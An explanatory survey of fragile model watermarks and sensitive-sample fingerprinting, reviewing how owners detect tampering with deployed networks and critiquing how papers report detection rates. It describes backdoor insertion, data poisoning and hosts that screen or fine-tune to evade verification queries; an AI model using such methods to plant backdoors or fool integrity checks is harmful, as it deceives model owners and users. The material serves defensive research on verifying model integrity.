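# Experimental settings and evaluation standards for fragile model watermarks

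## What a fragile model watermark is and how its sensitivity is measured

A fragile model watermark shows whether anyone has modified a neural network since its owner last handled it. Some are marks written into the network's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. Others are lists of inputs paired with the original network's answers. Both kinds are designed to break easily. If the mark no longer reads correctly, or the network answers one of the inputs differently, the owner concludes that the weights have changed. The idea comes from older work on images and video, where a fragile watermark shows that somebody has edited a file. Papers also call fragile model watermarks "sensitive samples" and "fragile fingerprints".

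### The owner's problem

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes the situation in which a model's owner needs a fragile watermark. A customer uploads a finished model, such as an image classifier (a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes), to a cloud company. The company runs the model and answers queries through an API, an interface through which a program sends an input and receives the model's output. The customer wants to know whether the model the company serves, f_θ′, is the same as the original, f_θ, where θ stands for all the original model's weights. The customer still has f_θ, but can only send inputs to f_θ′ and read its outputs.

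The two might differ for commercial reasons. He et al. cite a compression of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, that cut its storage by a factor of 49 and reduced its accuracy by 0.33%. A host who did this quietly would save money, and a customer who monitored accuracy would probably not notice. Attackers may also swap the model on its way to the host or in the host's storage. *VerIDeep* gives the example of a face recognition model that works normally except that it identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same man.

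Anyone who holds a model's file can check whether it has changed by using a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file does. Here the host holds the file, and a dishonest host can report the hash of the original while serving a different model. The owner therefore has to infer the state of the weights from the model's answers.

That inference can fail if the host can tell the owner's queries from everyone else's, because it could then keep the original model and use it only for the owner's queries. He and colleagues try to prevent this by making their inputs look almost like common ones. The concern is realistic, since *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on copyright watermarks in which the thief screens incoming queries with a second network and alters any that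 look like a verification attempt.

### Fragile and robust watermarks

Most research on model watermarks concerns theft. An owner suspects that somebody else is running a stolen copy of the model and wants proof, so the mark has to be robust: it must survive whatever the thief does to the copy. Xue and colleagues sort the possible attacks into three levels. The mildest includes fine-tuning, pruning, compression and retraining, which even an honest user might do. *From Bits to Beliefs*, a September 2026 paper on a robust fingerprint for language models, reports complete success in recovering the fingerprint at every level of pruning tested, a result that would be a total failure for a fragile watermark.

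Robust and fragile watermarks can work in similar ways. IPGuard, a robust method that Xue and colleagues describe, picks data points near the classifier's decision boundary (the set of inputs at which its top two or more classes are tied) and records the labels that the classifier gives them. Many fragile methods do the same, but they differ in how the maker selects the points and how many mismatches the verifier tolerates. IPGuard's verifier declares a suspicious model stolen if most of the labels still match, whereas the verifier of a fragile watermark typically raises the alarm at a single mismatch. A false alarm means wrongly accusing a user of theft if the watermark is robust, or a host of tampering if it is fragile.

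There are also semi-fragile watermarks, whose makers want them to survive routine changes such as compression and to break under harmful ones.

### Making the mark and checking it

An owner can either generate a watermark or embed one. To generate one without changing the model, the owner searches for test inputs, whose outputs are likely to change if the weights do, and records the model's outputs on them. One way to find test inputs is to move an image towards the decision boundary, where a small change in the weights can change the label. Another is to look for inputs whose outputs change fastest as the weights change. Ordinary inputs, drawn from normal use or from the dataset, serve as the baseline.

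Embedding changes the model itself. In *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues construct trigger images from a secret key, then fine-tune the model in two alternating stages so that it learns the labels of both the trigger images and the normal images. A more drastic proposal, which Xue and colleagues attribute to Szentannai and co-workers, replaces the network with a version that has the same responses and accuracy but whose output changes greatly after even a small change to the weights. Unlike generation, embedding can reduce some of the model's accuracy on its real task, which papers discuss under the name of fidelity.

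The check can be white-box, meaning the verifier reads the weights, or black-box, meaning the verifier only sends inputs and reads outputs. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) classifies methods by the access they need at each of the two stages. The twenty methods in its tables are divided as follows.

| | White-box check | Black-box check |
|---|---|---|
| Maker needs the model's internals | 7 | 10 |
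| Maker only queries the model | 0 | 3 |

No method fills the empty cell, and there seems to be little use for one, since a verifier who is allowed to read the weights later could probably have read them at the start. Of the thirteen methods with a black-box check, eleven generate their test inputs and two modify the model.

"Black-box" access can provide very different amounts of information, however, which strongly affects the results. The most informative API returns the probability of every class. Suppose a model gives a picture probabilities of 0.52 for "cat" and 0.48 for "dog", and these become 0.505 and 0.495 after the model is modified. An owner who sees the probabilities can detect the change. An owner with label-only access, which returns only the predicted class, gets "cat" both times and can detect a modification only if it moves some test input across the decision boundary.

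Language models add two more cases. They choose each token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of many thousands, and some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the k most likely tokens, called logprobs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses logprobs to detect changes. In logprobs, the cat example would be a move from −0.65 to −0.68. Other APIs return only text, which the host generates by sampling tokens according to their probabilities. An unmodified model can then give different replies to the same prompt, so a verifier has to collect many replies and compare their statistics. A result from an API that returns all probabilities is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would work with labels or sampled text.

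### What can happen to a model

A modification is any change to the deployed model, harmful or routine. A handful of them recur in nearly all the experiments.

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the size of the change depends on the number of steps, the data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The term "fine-tuning" alone therefore gives little indication of how much a model has changed. For example, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses between 1 and 512 steps, each on a single example.

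LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and is common with language models. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. LoRA can still shift every entry of W slightly, because the product BA has as many entries as W.

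Pruning sets some weights to zero, often the smallest ones, on the assumption that they matter least. Experimenters also prune at random. Quantization stores the weights with less numerical precision. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, and a 4-bit weight only 16. Hosts do both to save memory and computation. Quantization changes nearly all the weights, but each by a small amount, and a black-box verifier may have trouble detecting it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three statistical tests on quantized language models, and none reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

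A backdoor (or trojan) is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, like the glasses above. Unlike the changes described so far, inserting a backdoor is a goal, which an attacker can reach in several ways. He and colleagues list retraining selected neurons, fine-tuning on poisoned data (training examples that the attacker has doctored) and training a new model on poisoned data from scratch. A paper that reports detecting backdoors may therefore have shown mainly that its method detects fine-tuning. Testing whether the malicious content made any difference would require a comparison with harmless fine-tuning of the same size.

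Bit-flip attacks change bits in the memory that stores a model's weights. If a weight is stored as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127, flipping its top bit changes it by 128, half the range, so an attacker who picks the right few bits can do a lot of damage. Quantization, by contrast, shifts almost every weight slightly, so a test input that detects it may not respond to changes in the few weights an attacker has hit.

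### Three ways of reporting sensitivity

Sensitivity is the most important quality of a fragile watermark, and a survey by Gao and colleagues found that papers with black-box checks measure it in three ways. Some repeat the experiment N times and count the trials in which a label change was detected. Others modify the model once, send it N test inputs and count how many labels changed. The rest keep fine-tuning the model and track how its responses to the test inputs change. Some papers combine these methods, and the survey lists the work of He and colleagues under all three. For white-box checks, the survey's table lists only one procedure, which is to extract the mark from the modified model and compare it with the expected one.

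The survey's table describes the outcome of all three black-box procedures as the proportion of sensitive samples changed. That description fits the count of test inputs but not the count of trials, which can have a very different value.

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes after a modification. The detection rate is the share of modified models that a complete check, using all its inputs, reports as modified. Suppose a check has 10 test inputs and a modification flips each one independently with probability 0.2. The flip rate is 20%. The owner raises the alarm if at least one input flips, and the chance that none does is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so the detection rate is about 89%. Both numbers correctly describe the same experiment, but if one paper reported the flip rate and another the detection rate, a reader comparing them would think one method more than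 four times as good as the other.

In general, if each of n independent inputs flips with probability p,

detection rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The number of inputs does much of the work, as a few values show.

| Flip rate | Detection rate, 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 150 inputs | Inputs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 78% | 459 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% | 90 |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 21 |

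A weak method can thus match the detection rate of a strong one by using more inputs. The formula can also be used to calculate how sensitive each input must be to reach a given detection rate. *VerIDeep* claims in its abstract a detection rate above 99% with fewer than ten queries. To reach that rate with nine independent inputs, each input would have to reveal the modification about 40% of the time.

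The table also shows why every experiment should include ordinary inputs for comparison. Suppose a modification flips the model's predictions on 20% of the test inputs, so that 21 queries detect it with 99% probability. If it flips 1% of ordinary pictures, the same check with ordinary pictures would take 459 queries. If it flips 15% of them, the check would take only 29, and the test inputs offer little advantage.

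The assumption that test inputs flip independently is weak, because inputs produced by the same procedure, perhaps from similar pictures, may well flip together. If two of the ten inputs flip in every modified model, the flip rate is 20% and the detection rate is 100%. If all ten flip in one modified model out of five and none flip in the other four, the flip rate is still 20%, but the detection rate is also 20%. The detection rate therefore can't be calculated from the flip rate without knowing how the flips are distributed across models.

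The detection rate also depends on how many flips trigger the alarm. If the owner in the first example waits for two flips instead of one, the rate drops from 89% to 62%. Waiting can still be justified, because the same formula applies to false alarms, which also become more likely as test inputs are added. The false alarm rate is the share of checks on an unmodified model that report a modification, and a detection rate is hard to interpret without it. Suppose that numerical noise changes an unmodified model's answer to a test input once in 200 queries. A check with 10 independent inputs then gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, and one with 150 inputs does so 53% of the time.

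Some checks produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the owner must choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Papers often report the AUC so that the result doesn't depend on one threshold. This is the area under the curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores perfectly separate modified models from intact ones.

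A curve can show how the model's outputs on the test inputs change during continued fine-tuning. In one respect this is the most informative of the three formats, because it shows how small a modification the watermark can detect. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) plots such curves for what it calls the change rate, and the outputs on its test inputs change more during fine-tuning than those of an earlier method from 2022. But curves from different papers are comparable only if both papers used the same data and learning rate. A higher learning rate changes the model more at each step, which makes the watermark look more sensitive than it is.

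Terminology adds to the confusion. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) has a fairly typical set-up, with backdoors, fine-tuning at a small learning rate, pruning and 8-bit quantization, and its tables report the "detection success rate" of sensitive samples. The phrase sounds like a detection rate, but when applied to samples it more naturally means a flip rate. In the ten-input example, the flip rate is 20% and the detection rate is 89%.

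### What the survey asked for

Gao and colleagues end their 2024 survey by calling for work beyond image classifiers, on which nearly all the experiments had been done, and for a benchmark that tests the sensitivity of different methods under the same conditions. In the introduction they promise to discuss experimental settings, but the closing section addresses them only in the call for a benchmark.

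A revised version of *A survey of fragile model watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2026) appeared in the journal *Signal Processing* in January 2026. According to its abstract, the survey classifies methods by the two stages of embedding and verification, describes their strengths and limits, and discusses future directions. The abstract mentions neither experimental settings nor a benchmark, so it gives no indication that Gao, Cheng and Yin consider the matter solved.

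Other researchers have begun to address both requests. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024), which appeared three months after the survey, applied fragile watermarks to seven networks that transform or generate images. For language models, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) introduced a benchmark of graded modifications because the researchers knew of no existing one. The field as a whole still lacks a unified evaluation protocol and benchmark, which Liu and Xu (2026) list as remaining work in *A comprehensive survey of watermarking techniques for copyright protection and integrity verification*.

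## Sensitive-sample fingerprinting: the first sensitivity tests

*VerIDeep* (2018) reported the earliest sensitivity tests. He, Zhang and Lee published a revised version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019. They call a test input a "sensitive sample". The two versions share a method and most of the experiments, but some of the numbers differ, and each includes results missing from the other.

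### Searching for a sensitive input

Write f(W, x) for the network's outputs on an input x, where W stands for the weights the owner wants to check. Suppose somebody changes W by a small amount Δw. To a first approximation,

f(W + Δw, x) ≈ f(W, x) + (∂f/∂W)·Δw.

The gradient ∂f/∂W records how fast each output changes as each weight changes. The difference between the two models' answers is therefore about (∂f/∂W)·Δw. The owner doesn't know Δw but can choose x, so He and colleagues look for the x that makes the gradient as large as possible. They define the sensitivity of an input as

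S = ‖∂f/∂W‖²,

which is the sum of the squares of all the gradient's entries, over every output and every weight in W.

Their derivation treats the squared change in the output as proportional to S. This holds on average if Δw is equally likely to point in any direction, but it can fail badly for a particular modification. A small model with two weights, w = (4, −2), shows both the idea and the problem. It takes two numbers as input, computes the score 4x₁ − 2x₂, and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. The score changes by x₁ for each unit of change in the first weight and by x₂ for each unit in the second, so the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input. Suppose the host changes the weights to (4.1, −1.95).

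| Input | Score before | Score after | Label flips? | S for the score | S for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.2, 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.625 | no | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| B = (0.9, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.13 | no | 1.45 | 0.016 |
| C = (0.4, 0.82) | −0.04 | 0.041 | yes | 0.83 | 0.052 |

B has the largest gradient, and its score moves about five times as far as A's, so an owner who sees scores should use B. But B's score started so far from zero that its label doesn't change. An owner who sees only labels therefore learns nothing from B, but can detect the change with C.

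The last column shows why the method can still work with labels. A classifier's outputs are usually probabilities, and in this model the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The gradient of p is the input multiplied by p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, on the decision boundary. Maximising S for the probability therefore favours inputs near the boundary, even though the objective doesn't explicitly include distance from it. C is about three times as sensitive as B.

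A single input can also miss a modification entirely. If the host changes the weights to (4.08, −2.09), B's score is still exactly 2.00. This change is slightly larger than the previous one, and B has a large gradient, but the change is at right angles to the gradient, so the effects of the two weight changes cancel.

In a real network, the search starts from an ordinary picture and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase S. It keeps every pixel between 0 and 255 and stops when the picture differs too much from the original, so that the host won't notice anything odd. Each input took 3.2 seconds to generate on one graphics card. In the experiments, W contained only the weights of the last layer. He et al. justify this by noting that every existing attack had to modify that layer and that the output is most sensitive to it. They therefore did not search for inputs sensitive to changes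 confined to earlier layers.

### Inactive neurons and the choice of a set

Many image classifiers use a function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron outputs h and the next layer multiplies h by a weight w, the contribution is w·h, and its derivative with respect to w is h. When h is zero on a test input, the contribution is zero whether w is 0.5 or 5, so that input cannot be used to detect a change to w. Changes to the weights leading into the neuron also go undetected if the sum of its inputs stays below zero. For example, if a modification raises the sum from −0.3 to −0.1, ReLU still returns zero.

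To deal with this, He and colleagues choose several test inputs that activate different neurons, using a procedure they call Maximum Active-Neuron Cover (MANC). The owner first generates a large pool of candidates, 100 in the 2018 face-recognition experiment and 500 in 2019, and records which neurons each one activates. The procedure then repeatedly adds the candidate that activates the most neurons not yet covered, until the set has the required number of inputs. In their illustration, one input is already in the set and three candidates would add 4, 8 and 3 new neurons, so the procedure adds the second. This step-by-step choice doesn't always find the best set, but finding the best one is too slow when the pool is large.

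In an example from the face-recognition network, ten chosen inputs activated only 3,296 of 4,096 neurons (80.5%). A host could change the outgoing weights of the other 800 neurons by any amount without altering any of the ten answers. Such a change might also have little effect on ordinary pictures if those neurons are rarely active, but neither version tests this.

### Four attacks and how many queries they took

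He and colleagues reproduced four modifications from the literature, each on one model.

| Modification | Model and data | Effect of the modification |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan, by retraining selected neurons | VGG-16 on VGG-Face, 74.8% accurate | misclassified every face with the trigger |
| Poisoning, any wrong answer | 7-layer network on German traffic signs, 95.6% accurate | misclassified 98.6% of stop signs |
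| Poisoning, one chosen wrong answer | same | read 87.3% of stop signs as "speed limit 100" |
| Compression from 32-bit to 8-bit weights | 7-layer network on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), about 87.6% accurate | cut storage to a quarter |

The compressed model's accuracy fell to 84.1% in the 2018 version, but only to 86.94% in the 2019 version, where He and colleagues retrained the compressed model to preserve its accuracy.

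A check counted as successful if the modified model gave at least one test input a different top label. The 2019 results below are for inputs chosen by MANC, with label-only access. The last column gives how many ordinary pictures would be needed to reach 99%.

| Modification | 1 input | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Ordinary pictures for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 94.07% | 99.78% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 21 |
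| Poisoning, any wrong answer | 87.74% | 99.96% | 99.99% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 83 |
| Poisoning, chosen wrong answer | 97.80% | 99.99% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 77 |
| 8-bit compression | 51.07% | 84.44% | 95.28% | 99.17% | 99.96% | 126 |

These figures are the source of the headline detection rates, which were above 99% with fewer than ten queries in 2018 and above 99.95% in 2019. Compression is the limiting case for both. Two inputs are enough to detect the other three modifications more than 99% of the time.

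MANC seems to help by choosing inputs that tend to detect changes the others miss, as intended. If test inputs flipped independently, two of them would miss the compressed model 0.4893² = 24% of the time, but the measured rate is 15.56%. The relative gap is much larger for the first poisoning attack, with an expected 1.5% and a measured 0.04%. MANC also beat random selection from the same pool against all four attacks.

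The percentages are less informative about modified models in general. He and colleagues report averages over 10,000 repeats, and over 100 million repeats to measure miss rates as low as one in 100 million. Nobody can train 100 million trojaned networks, so the repeats must have varied the test inputs and reused the same modified models. They report one outcome per attack, which suggests they used one modified model of each kind. In that case, 94.07% is the share of single test inputs that exposed one particular trojaned model, which makes it a flip rate. It doesn't show how the result would vary across trojaned models with different triggers or different amounts of retraining. They also don't explain what changed between repeats. MANC always selects the same samples from a fixed pool, so the pool must have varied.

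The compression results contain a further discrepancy. According to the table above, eight inputs miss the compressed model 0.04% of the time, but in a separate table in the same paper, the method needs eight inputs to reach a 1% miss rate and 18 to reach 0.1%. The two tables can't both be right if they describe the same experiment. The 2018 version reports detection rates of 99.87% with eight inputs and 99.96% with ten, which are closer to the first table. Either table supports the claim of more than 99% detection with fewer than ten queries, but only the first supports the headline figure of 99.95%.

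### Ordinary pictures as a baseline

The comparison with ordinary pictures is probably the best part of the design, because it shows both how much the search for sensitive samples improves detection and how large the modifications were. If 21 ordinary faces expose the trojan with 99% probability, then the trojan changed the label of roughly one ordinary face in five. He et al. describe a trojaned model as one that behaves normally unless the trigger is present, but this one often misbehaved without it. Any customer with two dozen photographs and the original model's answers could have caught it. The poisoned models changed about one ordinary label in 18, and the compressed model about one in 28, so these were harder tests.

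The claim that sensitive samples need up to 103 times fewer queries comes from the most extreme setting, in which the owner accepts a miss rate of one in 100 million. At that rate, detecting the second poisoning attack takes 309 ordinary pictures or three sensitive samples. At a miss rate of 1%, sensitive samples need about 10 to 42 times fewer queries, depending on the attack. That is still a large saving, especially for a customer who pays per query.

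In 2018, He et al. also tried ways of making test inputs that take less computation. They added random noise to face pictures, rotated them or distorted them. All three methods exposed the trojan better than unmodified pictures did, but not as well as the gradient search.

### Labels, rankings and probabilities

The 2018 version repeats each experiment with six forms of output. With a single test input, the share of successful checks was as follows.

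| Output returned | Trojan | Poisoning, any wrong answer | Poisoning, chosen wrong answer | 8-bit compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 94.1% | 87.68% | 97.90% | 50.29% |
| Top 3 labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Top 5 labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Top label's probability, 2 decimals | 99.6% | 88.76% | 100% | 49.79% |
| All probabilities, 1 decimal | 99.8% | 88.76% | 100% | 54.07% |
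| All probabilities, 2 decimals | 100% | 88.76% | 100% | 71.21% |

Extra information usually helps, but how much depends on rounding. The traffic-sign network gives most classes a probability so small that it rounds to zero, so returning all the probabilities is hardly better than returning only the top label. Returning the three most likely labels works much better, because a list of labels shows changes among the runner-up classes even when their probabilities all round to 0.00.

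The results for the top label's probability against compression look wrong. They are slightly worse than those for the label alone with one input, and clearly worse with two, at 69.92% compared with 84.68%. He and colleagues define the probability outputs as coming in addition to the labels, so including them should never make the results worse. They explain that most of the top probabilities round to 100%, but that would matter only if the check compared the probabilities and ignored the labels.

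Within a single column, results for the same test input on the same compressed model range from 50% to 100%, depending on what the API returns. This range is the important result for the history of the field. The label-only results are the right comparison for most later work on image classifiers, and a later label-only comparison of several methods found sensitive-sample fingerprinting weaker than its original results suggest.

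### False alarms and small changes

He et al. claim a guaranteed false alarm rate of zero. They argue that a network is deterministic, so the same weights and input always produce the same output, and they report no false alarms in any of their experiments. But they describe running everything on one server, with one graphics card and one version of TensorFlow. A cloud host may use different hardware or process queries in batches, and either can change the last digits of a calculation. An input almost exactly on the decision boundary might then change label with no change to the weights. The perfect scores for the top three and top five labels are the most likely to be affected, because they may depend on the order of classes with almost equal, tiny probabilities. Testing for false alarms would have required running the unmodified model on several kinds of hardware, which they didn't do.

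The paper tested each of the four realistic attacks at a single strength and varied the extent of a modification in only one other experiment. That experiment used a single-layer model that recognised 40 people in the AT&T face dataset with 95% accuracy. Noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one was added to between 0.1% and 80% of the weights, chosen at random. The detection rate rose with the share of weights changed and with the number of test inputs, and it passed 95% when 1% of the weights had changed. This is the most useful kind of result for judging sensitivity, but the model has no hidden neurons, so the problem that MANC was built to solve doesn't arise. The experiment also varied only the number of weights changed, not the noise level. Noise at that level may be large compared with the weights, whereas fine-tuning and quantization make small changes to nearly all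 of them.

The tests omit some common modifications. He and colleagues didn't test pruning, though they expected their method to detect other kinds of compression "similarly", and they didn't fine-tune a model on harmless data for comparison with the trojan. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish an attack from a benign update, and that the owner has to generate new test inputs after every update.

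The 2019 paper adds a test against a host that knows the method. The attacker generates sensitive samples from the original model and fine-tunes the poisoned model on them to try to make it answer the owner's inputs correctly. The fine-tuning instead made the poisoning easier to detect. With one test input, the miss rate fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for the first poisoning attack and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the second, apparently because the extra training moved the weights even further from the original. But the attacker didn't have the owner's own test inputs. He and colleagues also show example pictures and measure the noise added, but they didn't train a detector to check whether a host could recognise the owner's queries.

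### AID and Bayesian optimization

According to *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, Aramoon, Chen and Qu's *AID* (2021) generates inputs that lie near the decision boundary and also activate many neurons. In the two-weight example above, it would search directly for inputs like C. He and colleagues deal with inactive neurons after the search, by choosing among finished candidates, whereas AID penalises them during the search. The survey warns that going through all the neurons makes generation unacceptably slow for large models.

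AID assumes label-only access from the start, and its tests cover more kinds of integrity breach. Aramoon, Chen and Qu report that it detected all eight kinds they tested, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, with at most four test inputs and no false positives. Detecting all eight kinds doesn't show how often the check would catch a new model modified in one of those ways.

Sources disagree about what access to the model AID needs. Aramoon's doctoral dissertation, *Intellectual Property Protection* (2022), presents it as a tool for buyers of commercial models and states that it requires no access to the parameters. The survey classifies AID among methods that need the model's internals to generate the inputs, which fits the survey's description of it as a search that inspects individual neurons. If the survey is right, a buyer who can only query the model would need the vendor's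 help to make the test inputs.

*Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) keeps the aim of finding the most sensitive input but replaces gradient ascent with Bayesian optimization. Gradient ascent improves one picture step by step, so it can get stuck at an input that is more sensitive than similar inputs but not the most sensitive overall. Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to estimate where a better input is likely to be and tries there next. It works poorly when it has to adjust thousands of pixels at once, so Kuttichira and colleagues first train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and can turn such lists back into pictures. They then search over these lists instead of the pixels. They developed the method further in *Verification of integrity of deployed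 deep learning models using Bayesian Optimization* (2022). According to the survey, the method becomes much slower when the model has many weights.

Kuttichira and colleagues also introduced a comparison with an earlier method, which He and colleagues couldn't make because they had no predecessor. They tested on the same modified models a random training picture as a baseline, a sensitive sample from the rival *VerIDeep*, and one from their own search. The survey lists AID and the 2022 paper among those that count how many of N test inputs catch a given modification. Their percentages are therefore flip rates, unlike the 99.96% that He and colleagues obtained from eight inputs together.

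## Test inputs on the decision boundary of image classifiers

In the two-weight example above, input C exposed the modification because its score was only 0.04 from zero. Sensitive-sample fingerprinting finds such inputs indirectly, by maximising a gradient. Most later methods for image classifiers search directly for images near the decision boundary, where the original model's top two classes have almost equal scores.

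### Why near-ties flip

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit. It turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). The ratio of two probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If a picture has a probability of 0.52 for "cat" and 0.48 for "dog", the two logits differ by ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08.

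Let m be the gap between the top two logits. Suppose a modification changes this gap by a random amount, which follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The label flips if the change closes the gap and reverses it, so

flip probability = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% when m = 0, 16% when m = s and 2.3% when m = 2s.

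The last layer of a network shows what s depends on. Each logit there is a weighted sum of the outputs h of the previous layer. If somebody adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight in the last layer, the gap changes by a normally distributed amount with

s = √2 · σ · ‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. With σ = 0.0001 and ‖h‖ = 20, s is about 0.0028. The cat picture's gap is 28 times as large, so its label will practically never flip. A picture with a gap of 0.0028 flips 16% of the time. An owner can improve on that by reducing m, or by finding a picture with the same gap that produces larger outputs in the previous layer. Doubling ‖h‖ doubles s and raises the flip probability to 31%.

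If K classes tie exactly and the noise affects them all alike (is exchangeable), each class is equally likely to get the highest score. The original label is kept with probability 1/K, so the flip probability is 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes, 75% for four and 90% for ten.

These calculations are idealised. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in particular directions and may favour some classes, so real shifts may not have a mean of zero or affect tied classes equally.

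Exact ties are also the inputs most prone to false alarms from numerical noise. Suppose moving the model to different hardware changes the gap by rounding errors with a standard deviation of 0.000001. An input with m = 0 would then flip half the time on an intact model. An input with m = 0.00001 would practically never flip from rounding, but the modification above would still flip it 49.9% of the time. Owners can therefore stop slightly short of the boundary and lose almost no sensitivity to modifications. The right distance depends on the size of the noise, which the papers discussed below on the generator, the iterative search, the sample pairs and IBSF don't report measuring.

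### A generator and an iterative search

Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, train a second network to produce test inputs. This generator turns a list of 512 random numbers into a picture. The owner chooses in advance which label the classifier should give to each picture, and this list of labels serves as a secret key. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

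L = L_cla + a · Var(P).

The first term is large when the classifier's labels differ from the key. The second term, weighted by *a*, is the variance of the classifier's probabilities, which is small when the classes have nearly equal probabilities.

The two terms conflict because the first favors a clear top class and the second favors a tie. Yin and colleagues report the class probabilities for one example from each version of the generator. With both terms, the top class gets 0.245 and the next five get between 0.146 and 0.149, so the logit gap is about 0.5. With the variance term alone, the top two classes get 0.216 and 0.211, a logit gap of about 0.02. The key thus seems to reduce sensitivity somewhat, though a larger a can restore it.

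Tests confirm that more labels flip as a increases. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 with added backdoor pictures. They report the share of 100 test inputs that kept their labels, averaged over the epochs. Converted to the share that flipped, their results are 0% for a = 1, 44% for a = 100, 57% for a = 200, 66% for a = 400 and 74% for a = 800. Larger ResNets gave between 73% and 77% at a = 800.

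The test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was harder. With a = 4,000, 32% of the test inputs flipped on average, but only 3% flipped in the worst epoch. Three flips out of 100 are still enough to raise an alarm, but an owner who could send only ten queries would probably have missed the modification in that epoch.

These experiments changed only what Yin and colleagues call the last layer, which they define as the final group of convolutional layers together with the output layer. In ResNet-18 this contains about three quarters of the weights, so the test is broader than the name suggests. They also plot a ResNet-18 experiment in which every weight could change, and there too the test inputs changed label much more often than those from a generator trained without the variance term.

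The generator's pictures look like noise, so a host could filter them out. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* starts from real training pictures instead. It builds on the observation that a network repeatedly learns and forgets certain pictures during training, and that its probabilities for these are unusually even. To turn any picture into one of this kind, the method computes the variance of the classifier's probabilities and changes every pixel by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that reduces the variance, up to 10,000 times. (The printed formula adds the gradient, which would increase the variance, so the sign is presumably a mistake.) In the CIFAR-10 example, the classifier gives the final picture nearly equal probabilities for all ten classes.

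Training the generator and updating the pixels both require the gradient of a loss that passes through the classifier. Calculating this gradient normally requires the classifier's weights, although both papers describe generation as black-box. An owner could estimate the gradient from queries, but this would be slow. The 2023 paper reports about 160 seconds for 10,000 steps on a picture with 12,288 pixel values, or 16 milliseconds a step, which leaves little time for estimation. Whether generation is black-box matters little in practice to an owner who has the model.

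The 2023 paper fine-tuned four models on ordinary training data for 100 epochs and measured the average flip rate of 100 test inputs. The results below are for the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁵.

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary pictures | Generator (2022) | Iterative search (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 0.06% | 38% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.21% | 21% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.91% | 19% | 83% |
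| TinyImageNet | 200 | 2.90% | 12% | 50% |

For ten classes, the iterative search comes fairly close to the idealised limit of 90%. For TinyImageNet the limit is 99.5%, and the search reaches about half that, probably because it can't make so many classes tie. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* measured how unequal the logits remained after 1,000 steps of the same kind of search, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient was 0.07 with 10 classes, 4.46 with 43 and 41.95 with 102.

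The 2023 paper also added Gaussian noise to all the weights. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 changed the predicted label for 70% of the test inputs, compared with 0.05% of ordinary pictures and 2% of the generator's pictures. On TinyImageNet, it changed the label for only 22% of the test inputs. The method does detect changes of this size, as the abstract claims, if the owner sends all 100 inputs. With one query, the chance of detection on TinyImageNet is about one in five.

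### PublicCheck

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) is designed to let anyone who uses a model check it, including customers who don't trust the host. A trusted third party stores a large pool of test inputs and gives each customer a few to use once. Single use prevents a host from recognising old queries and replaying the right answers.

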